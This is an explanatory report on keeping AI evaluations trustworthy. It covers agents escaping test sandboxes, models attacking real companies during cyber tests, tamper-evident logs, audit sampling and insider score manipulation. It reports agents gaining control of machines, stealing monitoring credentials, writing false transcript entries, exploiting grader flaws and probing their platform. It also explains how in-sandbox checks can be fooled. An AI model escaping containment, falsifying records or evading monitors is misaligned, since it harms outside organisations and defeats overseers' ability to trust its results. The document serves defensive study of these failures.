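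The search requires a reliable list of what should be there. A package service should contain only packages, so a routine comparison with such a list could have found the stray file of 20 April, five weeks before agents first reached the internet through the service. Comparing the whole contents is safer than looking for traces seen in an earlier incident. After the rebuild, the agents stored their messages in a new form, which a search for the old form would have missed.

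### Tests that reached real companies

In a second group of cases, a way through the boundary was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find one. All the cases in this group involved Irregular, which Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes as a startup that several leading AI developers trust to test their models.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the best-known of these cases happened. The test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether anyone was using it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions gave the model the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in most runs it kept to those addresses. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real website instead, which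 was possible because internet access was on.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, the earliest from April. It had begun reviewing its test runs a week earlier, after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three by the next day.

In the four runs that attacked the company with the matching name, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The malicious package on PyPI was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them belonging to a security company. In the third incident, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so the absence of complaints is poor evidence that a boundary held. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini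 AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

Meta's disclosure followed on 5 August. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned whether Meta's containment and real-time detection were adequate. In a statement to CNN quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access and that the model had then exploited a security flaw in another company's systems.

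Google's case was the last to become public, although the test took place in May. On 18 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that one company had the same name as a fictional target, and that Gemini entered the other two with credentials from public repositories. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* says instead that all three companies had the same names as fictional targets.

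Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases. Google took this to mean that its safety measures had worked, and gave that as its reason for not making the incidents public. But the boundary had already failed when Gemini stopped, and a model that behaved worse could have used the same opening.

The developers had all used Irregular as their tester, so they shared its mistakes. If three of them had reported clean results from Irregular's tests, the fourth would have learned little about whether its own test was closed. Irregular says the disclosures are not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make them a single incident. Correcting one setting may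 close the opening for everyone, but someone still has to trace what each model did after it got out.

Irregular argues that the breaches were hard to spot because they happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious actions anyway. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, replied in The Record that Irregular should have solved this problem before offering its services.

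Anthropic's figures support Irregular's view on reading transcripts. Six of 141,006 runs went wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of finding one, reviewers would have needed to read about 39% of the runs, or some 55,000 transcripts, and to recognise the problem when they saw it.

The argument is much weaker for the network, because the setting was wrong whether or not a model took advantage of it. A tester could have discovered that the environment was not closed before the first run by opening any outside website from one of the affected machines. Anthropic itself lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner.

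Telling the model that it is offline does not replace that check. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian government warns testers against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the false statement that the models were offline probably did some harm, because it encouraged them to mistake real companies for part of the exercise.

### What a clean result proves

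A tester who attempts connections should do so from the agent's position, with the agent's permissions, while the test is running. At least one attempt should be to a permitted service and should succeed. This known-answer test shows that the machine is connected, since a disconnected machine would also fail to reach the internet.

Suppose every forbidden attempt fails. If the tester chose the attempts at random and independently, it is possible to calculate how much this shows. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen attempt gets through. The probability that all n attempts fail is then

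(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean series would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 blocked attempts the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a run of blocked attempts this long would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the environment has a 95% chance of being closed.

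The bound would have been useful for Irregular's tests, where ordinary internet connections worked and even a few attempts would have revealed the fault. It is far less useful when nearly everything is blocked and one weak route remains.

If exactly one of 10,000 possible routes out of the environment is open, a random attempt has a 0.01% chance of succeeding. A tester who makes 300 random attempts will find nothing about 97% of the time and will correctly report that the success rate is below 1%. But an agent that tries each route in turn is certain to find the open one within 10,000 attempts. If 1,200 agents divide the routes among themselves and share what they find, none needs more than nine attempts.

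The tester has put an upper limit on how often random attempts succeed on average, but the agents need only one success and can choose where to look. Their chance of getting out depends on whether an open route exists and whether they can find it. Even without repeating any attempts, a tester choosing at random would need to try 9,500 of the 10,000 routes to have a 95% chance of finding the open one.

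Agents also learn from failure, so their attempts are not independent. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through the same service. Even if the attempts had been independent and random, three failures would have ruled out very little, since the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate is 63% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few attempts). Repeating the same three requests a thousand times would have given a much lower bound without testing the route that eventually worked.

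In their October guidance, the US agencies tell testers to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If so, a tester gains more from removing routes out of the environment than from checking a sample of them. An environment with one gateway and five permitted destinations has few enough known routes to check them all. The gateway could still have undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw of that kind in the package service.

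## Checking the machines and the records

The 60% score could be wrong even if nothing left the environment. The agent or a person with an account could have changed a file on the test machines, replaced the scoring program or edited a transcript. The investigator therefore has to examine the machines and the records too, knowing that anyone who tampered with them may also control what the investigator sees.

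### Why a clean report from inside is weak evidence

An independent check does not rely on the component, account or person it is checking. The case for insisting on independent checks has three premises:

1. Every check reads the environment through some component, such as a program that lists files, the shell that runs this program, or a log.
2. Anyone who can alter the environment may be able to alter that component too.
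3. An altered component can give a clean report on an altered environment.

A clean report from inside the test environment is weak evidence that the environment is intact. An alarm from inside is stronger evidence of a problem, because a culprit who controls the check usually wants it to show nothing wrong. The exception is a saboteur who wants the developer to throw away a good test.

Suppose the investigator puts the chance that someone altered the machines at 10%. The check detects an alteration 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the culprit can't touch the check, a clean report lowers that chance to about 1%. If there is a 50% chance that the culprit has disabled the check, the same clean report lowers it only to about 6%.

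The second premise is the one open to dispute, because an agent with few permissions may be able to alter its own working files but not replace the system's programs. The argument is therefore weaker where permissions are tight. But permissions can change during a run. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two of its agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. An investigator who relied on the permissions in the configuration file would have been wrong about which part of the system those agents were in.

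Other agents have full control from the start. In *Avalon-M1*, a project that trains groups of agents to work together, the agents share an administrator's shell in their sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there. Its developers found agents probing the platform in 25 environments. In one, a hacking exercise, this happened in 23 of 146 sessions. The platform attacks listed in the paper only ended the agents' own sessions, but they show that a tester can't assume agents won't interfere with the platform.

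### Comparing a machine with its baseline

Because of this, *Avalon-M1* treats everything inside the sandbox as untrusted. The reference answers stay on an outside server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only when the server grades a submission. During setup, the server also fetches a baseline list of the programs that build the agents' code and the files it will grade. The list includes the time each file was last changed, which the agents don't have permission to reset.

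The server later fetches a new list and compares it with the earlier one. It repeats the comparison before blocking anything, and again after grading but before awarding credit. If it compared the lists only before grading, it would miss a file that changed during grading.

*Avalon-M1* rejects a simpler method, in which the sandbox checks its own tools by computing their hashes, because it is circular. A hash is a short, fixed-length value calculated from a file's contents, and it will almost certainly change if the contents do. The programs that compute the hashes are in the same sandbox as the tools they check, so an altered program could return the expected value. Sending in a fresh checking program doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent controls the shell that would run it.

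The same objection applies in part to the method the developers chose. Their server makes the comparison outside the sandbox, but programs inside it produce the list. The developers acknowledge that an agent could escape notice by replacing several of those programs in a coordinated way. They have not seen this happen, and they log every tool call outside the sandbox, so searching that log for changes to system folders should reveal it. If someone does search it, the outside log is the stronger of the two checks.

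After a suspicious release test, the investigator can stop the machine, copy its disk and read the copy on a clean computer, without relying on any program from the suspect machine. This is impractical while agents are still training. Stopping the machine loses whatever existed only in its memory. The investigator also has to arrange the copy in advance, because many test systems delete a sandbox as soon as its run ends.

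A comparison can only reveal changes made after the baseline. In July, OpenAI's agents got the package service to store their own machine image (the template from which a new machine starts) under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine used it. If a machine had used it before the tester took the baseline, no later comparison would have revealed the substitution. The tester should therefore record the approved image's hash when the image is built, store it elsewhere, and compare it with the hash of the image each machine is about to start from, since a matching name doesn't show that the image is the approved one.

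A protection may not be working even if its files are unchanged. One *Avalon-M1* task was to write a database server from scratch in the programming language Rust. An agent submitted a Rust program that just started a Python server. A restricted environment should have prevented this, but it had never worked. Each time it failed to start, the grader silently ran the submission with full access. One deliberate attempt to do something forbidden would have exposed the problem, which a file comparison would have missed.

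The apparatus itself can also send the agent answers that were meant to stay outside the environment. In 60 of the project's environments, some form of the answer reached the agents, most often through feedback, tool results or error messages. One set of software tasks listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission. An investigator should therefore read everything the apparatus sent to the agent.

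These findings come from the developers' own audits of training environments, and the paper doesn't report any outside attempt to defeat the file comparison. Each audit round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, and the developers found many of the problems only because agents had already exploited them. A release test with 100 runs will expose far fewer weaknesses this way.

### If the outside checker is compromised

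The outside server is also a computer, and someone may be able to alter it, just as OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security sensors. The second premise then applies to the outside checker, to whatever checks it, and so on without end.

Whether a checker is independent depends on whom the investigator suspects. A server outside the sandbox is independent of an agent confined to the sandbox, but not of the administrator who maintains the server. It is enough to have several checkers that the same culprit is unlikely to control at once, even if each of them could be corrupted by someone.

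Suppose a culprit has a 10% chance of corrupting each of two checkers. If the chances are independent, the culprit has a 1% chance of corrupting both. If one administrator account controls both checkers, that chance stays at 10%, and the second checker adds almost no protection. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the events of July, and now says that each security goal needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another, and that companies should expect models to attack the controls themselves.

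Each check relies on another component, so checking has to stop at components that the tester decides to trust. *Avalon-M1* lists these as the core of the sandbox software, the server that runs the environment and the platform's outside services, such as the one that controls network access. An investigator can use such a list to see what to examine by other means and which administrators could falsify a comparison, but listing the components doesn't make them trustworthy.

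Moving more of the work outside the sandbox also creates risks. The developers considered building and grading submissions on the outside server, which would have made tampering in the sandbox irrelevant. They decided against it because the agents' code would then have run next to the answers. An outside checker is safer if it reads data from the environment without running any of its code.

### How a tamper-evident log works

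Inspectors can compare a machine with an approved image, but they can't check a transcript this way because its contents don't exist until the run takes place. Instead, a tamper-evident log links each entry to all the earlier ones, so that a later change leaves a mismatch.

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, describes a common design, the hash chain. In slightly different notation, its rule is

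h_i = H(h_(i−1) || m_i).

Here m_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || means joining one piece of data to the end of another. The chain starts from an agreed value h₀, such as a row of zeros. To add an entry, the logging program joins it to the previous hash, calculates the hash of the result and stores the new hash beside the entry. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and all earlier ones.

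Suppose the scorer logs 17, 21 and 22 tasks solved in three batches, a total of 60. To keep the arithmetic short, this example replaces H with a toy function that adds the entry to the previous value, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. Starting from 0, the first value is 17² = 289. The second is 100, from (289 + 21)² = 96,100, and the third is 884, from (100 + 22)² = 14,884.

An employee who wants a result below 50% then changes the second entry from 21 to 9, which brings the total down to 48.

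| Batch | Original entry | Original value | Entry after the change | Value that now fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 289 | 17 | 289 |
| 2 | 21 | 100 | 9 | 804 |
| 3 | 22 | 884 | 22 | 276 |

If the employee changes only the entry, the log still shows 100 beside it, but anyone who repeats the calculation gets 804. If the employee also replaces the 100 with 804, the third value no longer matches when someone recalculates it.

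The toy function has only 1,000 possible hashes, so a forger could easily find another entry with the same hash. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find a SHA-256 collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash.

Kao proves that forging a chain with the same final hash is about as hard as finding a collision. If two different logs of the same length end in the same hash, either their last steps had the same inputs or the forger has found a collision. If the inputs were the same, the last entries match and so do the hashes before them, so the same argument applies one step earlier. Since the logs differ somewhere, there must be a collision at one of the steps. The chance of producing two different logs with the same final hash is at most n times the chance of finding a collision, where n is the number of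 entries in the longer log. Even a million entries make little practical difference, because the chance of finding a collision is so small.

The proof compares final values, so it helps only someone who knows the original final value. The employee could delete the third entry along with its hash. The remaining values, 289 and 100, would still be consistent, and the log would show 38 solved tasks. Or the employee could make the change and recalculate everything after it, which gives 289, 804 and 276, also a consistent chain. In both cases, the fraud can be detected only if someone else has kept the original final value, 884.

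That copy has to be recent. If the last value stored elsewhere is the 100 from the end of the second batch, it protects the first two entries, but anyone with access to the log can still replace or delete the third. More frequent outside copies leave a forger less time. Since a SHA-256 value is only 32 bytes, a developer could easily send one to an outside organisation every few minutes. Kao proposes storing such values periodically in an external log.

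In Kao's design, the recorder also signs each entry with a secret key. This stops someone without the key from forging entries, but not an employee or intruder who has it. Kao leaves the case of a compromised key to future work.

In 2,000 randomised trials, the verification step of one Python library that keeps logs of this kind caught every altered, reordered, inserted or deleted entry. The mathematics predicts this result, so the trials mainly show that the programmers implemented the design correctly. Random damage to a finished log is much easier to detect than a forgery by someone who knows the design and rebuilds the whole chain.

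The test also doesn't show whether the entries were true. If the scorer records 21 solved tasks when the agent solved 9, the chain will preserve the 21. Kao writes that valid evidence "can only originate from honest executions", but "honest" here describes the signing procedure, which can run correctly and still sign a false statement.

### How complete were OpenAI's records?

July's events led to an unusually thorough check of OpenAI's records. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined them at OpenAI's offices. They had a copy of the message board that the agents had set up in the package service, and transcripts from the agents that used it. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files. Reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

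By their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents who wrote them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three to their authors. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and only a quarter of a larger sample of about 300 messages about the attack.

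Searching by known signs of the break-in had therefore missed most of the activity. OpenAI then ran a much simpler search for every transcript from the same test between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300.

METR repeated its check with 100 messages and the larger set. It traced 93 messages to the exact action that produced them. For six more, it found the probable author but not the action, and it could not trace the remaining one. METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of the smaller counts is probably off by one. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

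These two figures differ because some transcripts were incomplete. Some ended too early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's container was reset, which also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. One agent found its own messages on the board and said it did not remember sending them. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

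How much can 100 messages show? If one message in 100 has no author in the set, the best estimate of the missing share is 1%. The 95% upper bound works as it did for the blocked connection attempts, except that the sample may now contain one miss:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.7%.

The sample therefore supports the claim that the set includes whoever wrote more than 95% of the messages, though only just. The exact actions were missing in seven cases out of 100, which gives an upper bound of 12.7% on the missing share. The transcripts probably contain about 93% of the actions behind the messages, but the true share could be as low as 87%. In that case, nobody could read the full origin of about 8,000 of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board.

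A sample this small revealed the large gap in the first set, but it would probably miss anything rare, as would a random sample of Anthropic's runs. If a few agents outside the set had written 63 of the messages, or one in every thousand, the sample would include none of them about 90% of the time.

The check also can't detect a message that someone deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, because it starts with messages on the board and looks for them in the transcripts. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. But agents had gained administrator control over the machines behind the package service by 19 July, and METR had no transcripts from that day. METR considers significant changes unlikely but can't rule them out. A hash chain of the service's activity, with the value for 13 July stored elsewhere, would have shown whether anyone had altered the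 record for the period METR was investigating.

The order of events was uncertain too, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from the times around it. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. As an independent check, OpenAI looked up 20 exact times, and METR's estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. An argument that one agent's action caused another's is therefore weak if the two were only a minute apart.

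### False entries and OpenAI's assurance

At least 96 transcripts, or 7%, contained false entries. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed several cases it knew about from other evidence. The percentage covers only agents that used the message board, so it can't simply be extended to the rest of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests.

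The false entries were obvious tests of a technique, and METR found no transcript in which an agent had used it to fake a solution. A successful large-scale falsification might leave no trace in the transcript, but METR argues that agents would probably have produced some intermediate cases first, and it found none. This argument is reasonable for agents whose practice was recorded, but it would be much weaker for an employee, who could practise somewhere else.

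In its own report, published on the same day, OpenAI appears to disagree. It says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But METR found false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

The two may be compatible if they are about different records. METR explains that agents often edited log files inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts because a separate mechanism recorded them. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use another record that contained no false outputs. But METR guesses that a grader checking how an agent had solved its task would have read transcripts like the ones METR had.

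OpenAI may instead mean something narrower by "affected". METR, too, found no case in which an agent successfully changed an entry already in its transcript. The outputs in question were false when the transcript recorded them. In that sense nobody altered the record, just as adding a false entry to a hash chain doesn't alter the entries already there. The graders were also unaffected, because no grader read the transcripts in OpenAI's version of the test.

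Both reports can therefore be right if OpenAI means only that nobody rewrote its logs and no score changed. They conflict if OpenAI means that everything its monitors saw was true, and if those monitors read the transcripts that METR examined. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside METR's remit. OpenAI could resolve the question by saying which record its monitors use and whether the false outputs in those 96 transcripts appear in it.

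Until then, an investigator shouldn't assume that the transcripts are true because the logs are intact. The investigator needs to compare each transcript with something its agent didn't control, such as the target machine's own records. The agents' written reasoning can also help. METR looked for evidence that agents falsified their reasoning and found none. In one transcript, a command returned a false output, and the agent celebrated the successful test in its next piece of reasoning.

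### Using AI analysts to read the records

METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol because there was too much material for people to read. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average were two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, which would take one full-time reader around 65 years. The agents traced the sampled messages, searched for false entries and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

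The investigators caught several serious errors, some only after a while. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the false entries, and METR found them only through follow-up work.

Other errors were matters of judgement. METR says its AI analysts often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because other agents had approved it. Errors like these bias the conclusions in one direction, so reading more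 summaries by the same model won't cancel them out.

About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that examined the evidence, so the examination was not fully independent. METR found no sign that its AI analysts had lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. It also notes that reading about agents that helped one another might have encouraged the analysts to do the same. An investigator could reduce this risk by giving some of the same transcripts to a model from another developer, though models with similar training may still miss some of the same things.

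METR thinks careful people would have avoided most of these errors if they had enough time, but that people could not have finished the investigation in the time available. Its staff checked what they could by hand, which was difficult because short extracts made little sense without context.

A known-answer test would at least show how often the AI analysts miss false entries. Before the analysis begins, the investigator could add 50 transcripts containing planted false entries, without telling the analysts. If they find 40 of the 50, they miss about one in five, and the 96 transcripts that METR found would suggest a true total of about 120. This estimate assumes that the planted entries are as hard to notice as the real ones, and nobody can be sure of that for falsifications subtler than any found so far.

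## Insider manipulation and the limits of outside audit

If an employee is responsible for the false 60% score, there may have been no breach of the boundary and no tampering with the logs. The employee had permission to be there, and the logs may show only what looks like ordinary work.

Someone with legitimate access has at least six ways to move a score across the 50% limit for a wide release:

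- Change a task or a setting, for example by shortening the time limit.
- Leak the questions to the staff who train the model. If 20 of the 100 tasks leak and the model solves all of them, it needs to solve only half of the rest to score 60%.
- Load a different version of the model, such as one that still has its safety filters on.
- Discard runs. If the model solved 60 tasks and someone writes off 25 of those successes as machine failures, the score becomes 35 out of 75, or 47%.
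- Edit the stored results.
- Leave inconvenient results out of the report.

Discarded runs are especially hard to judge afterwards, because machines do fail and an honest tester also throws some runs away.

Insider manipulation doesn't take much technical skill. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) rate threats to outside testing from 1 to 5, once for the attacker's resources and once for how deliberate the act is. A disgruntled contractor who sabotages a test gets a 1 for resources and a 5 for intent. An evaluator who carelessly leaves login details in an unsecured file store gets a 2 for intent. Both scenarios are invented, so they illustrate what could happen but not how often it does.

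### Selection, leaks and a drug laboratory

Documented cases of manipulation in AI evaluation tend to involve selection and leaks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Shivalika Singh and colleagues about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. One leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model there and published the top scorer.

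Picking the best of 27 model versions inflates a score just as picking the best of ten runs does. On 100 tasks where a typical version scores 50, the top score among 27 equally good versions would average about 60. The 27 versions were presumably not equally good, so part of the winner's lead may have been real, but a reader who doesn't know about the other 26 can't tell how much.

Trask and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Such leaks can be accidental, and neither finding involves anyone altering a record.

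Forensic science has a well-documented case of deliberate falsification. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory that tested suspected drugs for criminal trials, pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges that included tampering with evidence. She had reported results for samples she never tested, and a few times she had turned a negative sample into a positive one. She reported far more samples than her colleagues did, and her managers attributed this to hard work.

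As a safeguard, a second chemist at the laboratory confirmed each result by machine. But the first chemist prepared the material for the second, and if their results conflicted, the sample went back to her. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases connected with her work. Many of her results were probably correct, but she had made it hard to rely on any of them.

If a second team checks an AI test score using transcripts that the first team chose, it is checking only what the first team wanted it to see. The second team should collect its own material, and a third person should settle any disagreement.

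### Dividing the work and naming the accounts

The simplest safeguard is to have different people run the test, score it and approve the result. Tlaie and Farrell recommend having the computer system enforce this by letting only certain accounts finalise or publish a result, so that an employee who edits a score can't also approve it. The safeguard fails if the three people collude, and it may fail even if they don't. If they all expect a bonus when the model ships, each may resolve small doubts in favour of shipping it.

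Under two-person approval, nobody can change a task, a setting or the scorer until a colleague agrees. This prevents one person from quietly changing the time limit, for example, but only if the colleague reads the change before approving it. It does not prevent acts that require no change to the system, such as reading the questions and telling a friend about them.

Named accounts give each person their own login, so that a log entry points to somebody. This mainly stops people from hiding behind a shared account. It misses stolen passwords, and it misses any act that looks normal whoever performs it. Most of its value is probably deterrence. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, takes a rule for this from cryptography. Let q be the chance of getting caught, C the cost to the cheat of getting caught, and G the expected gain. Cheating doesn't pay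 if

q × C > G.

If an employee would gain a $50,000 bonus from a false score and lose $500,000 in future earnings if caught, a chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter them. But if the employee's managers want the false score too, the employee may lose almost nothing by being caught, and then even a very high chance of detection won't be enough.

### Fixing the plan before the test

A written test plan stops an insider from choosing the rules after seeing the results. It should state the model version, the tasks, the number of runs, the time limit, the acceptable reasons for discarding a run and the limit for release.

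Small choices in a test's design can also change its result. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with a method that limits how much it can learn from any single piece of text. Google gave the model 50 tokens from a training document, checked whether it produced the next 50, and repeated this about a million times. Google found no detectable memorisation. A tester who used longer prompts or accepted near matches might get a different result. In *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, Dreben argues that developers who release models of this kind should register their test protocols in advance.

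A developer may not want to publish a plan that reveals its tasks. It can publish this value instead:

c = H(plan || nonce).

As in the tamper-evident log, H is a hash function and || joins two pieces of data. The nonce is a random string that the developer uses once and keeps secret. After the test, the developer gives the plan and the nonce to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the result matches c, the plan is the one the developer committed to, because finding a second plan that also gives c would require a hash collision.

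The nonce is needed because plans are easy to guess. Suppose a rival knows everything in the plan except the time limit, the number of runs and the release limit, and can think of 20 likely values for each. A laptop could hash all 8,000 possible plans in well under a second and see which one matches. With a random 128-bit nonce, the rival would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ strings for each plan.

The developer must also fix the nonce's length beforehand. Otherwise the plan "limit 5" with the nonce "0381" gives the same string, and so the same hash, as the plan "limit 50" with the nonce "381".

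A commitment doesn't show that anyone followed the plan. An insider could also publish ten commitments and later open only the convenient one, or run the test privately first and then commit to a plan that suits the outcome. The first trick fails if an outside registry numbers every commitment and expects the developer to open all of them. Running the test first is harder to stop because it leaves no trace in the commitment.

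### Accounting for every run

A private trial run should appear in a complete list of runs. If the developer has to report every run, including those that crashed or were stopped early, nobody can present the best of ten runs as the only one. Discarded runs also stay visible, along with the reasons for discarding them.

The list of runs needs to be checked against an independent count. The computers that serve the model record each request, and the finance department knows how much computing time the test used. If the report lists 100 runs and the bill is for 1,000, the other 900 need an explanation. This check misses any run that an insider charged to another project, and it can't detect leaked questions or the use of the wrong model.

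### What 60 reruns can show

The last safeguard is for another team to repeat a random selection of tasks on its own copy of the apparatus. Suppose someone altered 5% of a large set of results. A randomly chosen result is genuine with probability 0.95, so 60 of them are all genuine with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The chance that the selection includes at least one altered result is therefore

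1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

For a given share of altered results and a given number of randomly chosen tasks to rerun, the chance of including an altered result hardly depends on the size of the full set if that set is large, and is higher if it is small. If someone altered 5 of 100 results and the team reran 60 different tasks, the rerun would include an altered one about 99% of the time.

A careful culprit would alter fewer results. If the model solved 510 of 1,000 tasks, changing 11 successes to failures lowers the score to 49.9%. Sixty random reruns would have about a 50% chance of including at least one of the 11. Anyone who wanted a lower score would have had no reason to create false successes, so the second team can rerun only reported failures, which raises the chance to about 76%.

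It also matters when the sample is chosen. If the culprit knows in advance which 60 tasks the second team will repeat, those 60 results will all be genuine. In Cankaya's proposal for checking AI agreements between rival states, the inspected side first hands over signed hashes of all its records. After that, the inspector chooses a random sample and demands to see the originals. The same order works inside a company, provided the people under inspection can't influence which records are chosen.

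The calculation so far gives the chance that an audit includes an altered result. The auditor may still not recognise it, because a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next even without tampering.

Suppose that an honest rerun contradicts the original result 15% of the time. In 60 reruns the team should then expect nine contradictions even if nobody cheated. If someone reversed 5% of the results, a rerun contradicts a reversed result 85% of the time, and the overall rate becomes

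0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.185,

which gives about 11 contradictions in 60. But chance alone typically shifts the count by about three. If the team raises the alarm at 15 or more, it will accuse an honest tester about 3% of the time and catch the dishonest one only about 13% of the time. The 95% has shrunk to 13%. For an 80% chance of catching the culprit, with a 5% risk of a false accusation, the team would need nearly 700 reruns.

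The direction of the contradictions helps distinguish manipulation from honest variation. Honest variation should turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures, at rates the team can estimate from repeated runs. Someone who lowered the score would have added only contradictions in which a failure becomes a success.

Even so, a rerun can't show that any particular result is false. A model that solves a task 85% of the time fails the other 15%, so if a recorded failure becomes a success on the rerun, the original failure could have been genuine or falsified. Cankaya makes a similar point about mismatches in general, which may come from cheating, a random hardware error or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

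In an AI test, the first of those checks can take little work. The second team rescores the stored answers from the original runs with its own copy of the scorer. If the scorer only compares strings, variation in the model's answers no longer matters, and the chance of catching an edited score is close to the original 95%. Rescoring misses runs that were discarded and transcripts that were altered to match the false scores. It also misses a swapped model, since the stored answers came from the model that ran. Reruns can detect a swap if the second team gets its copy of the model directly from the release system.

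### Hiding the questions and the model at once

Leaks are harder to prevent when two organisations take part. An outside evaluator who sends questions to a developer's model reveals those questions to the developer, while a developer who gives the evaluator the model risks having it stolen.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side had to take that risk. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a leaked test to an exam whose questions a student has seen in advance.

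OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote PySyft, had tried the method with Anthropic and AISI in 2024, but only to test GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a public dataset.

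The test runs in an enclave, a machine whose processor encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before passing control to it.
2. The processor signs the hashes with a key derived from a secret number that the manufacturer put into the chip.
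3. Each side compares the hashes with the ones it expects, which it can work out by building the same software from public source code. It also supplies a fresh random number that must appear in the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends total scores to the evaluator. The host then shuts it down.

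Both sides may also want to keep some of their program code secret. They can black out that code, provided it uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

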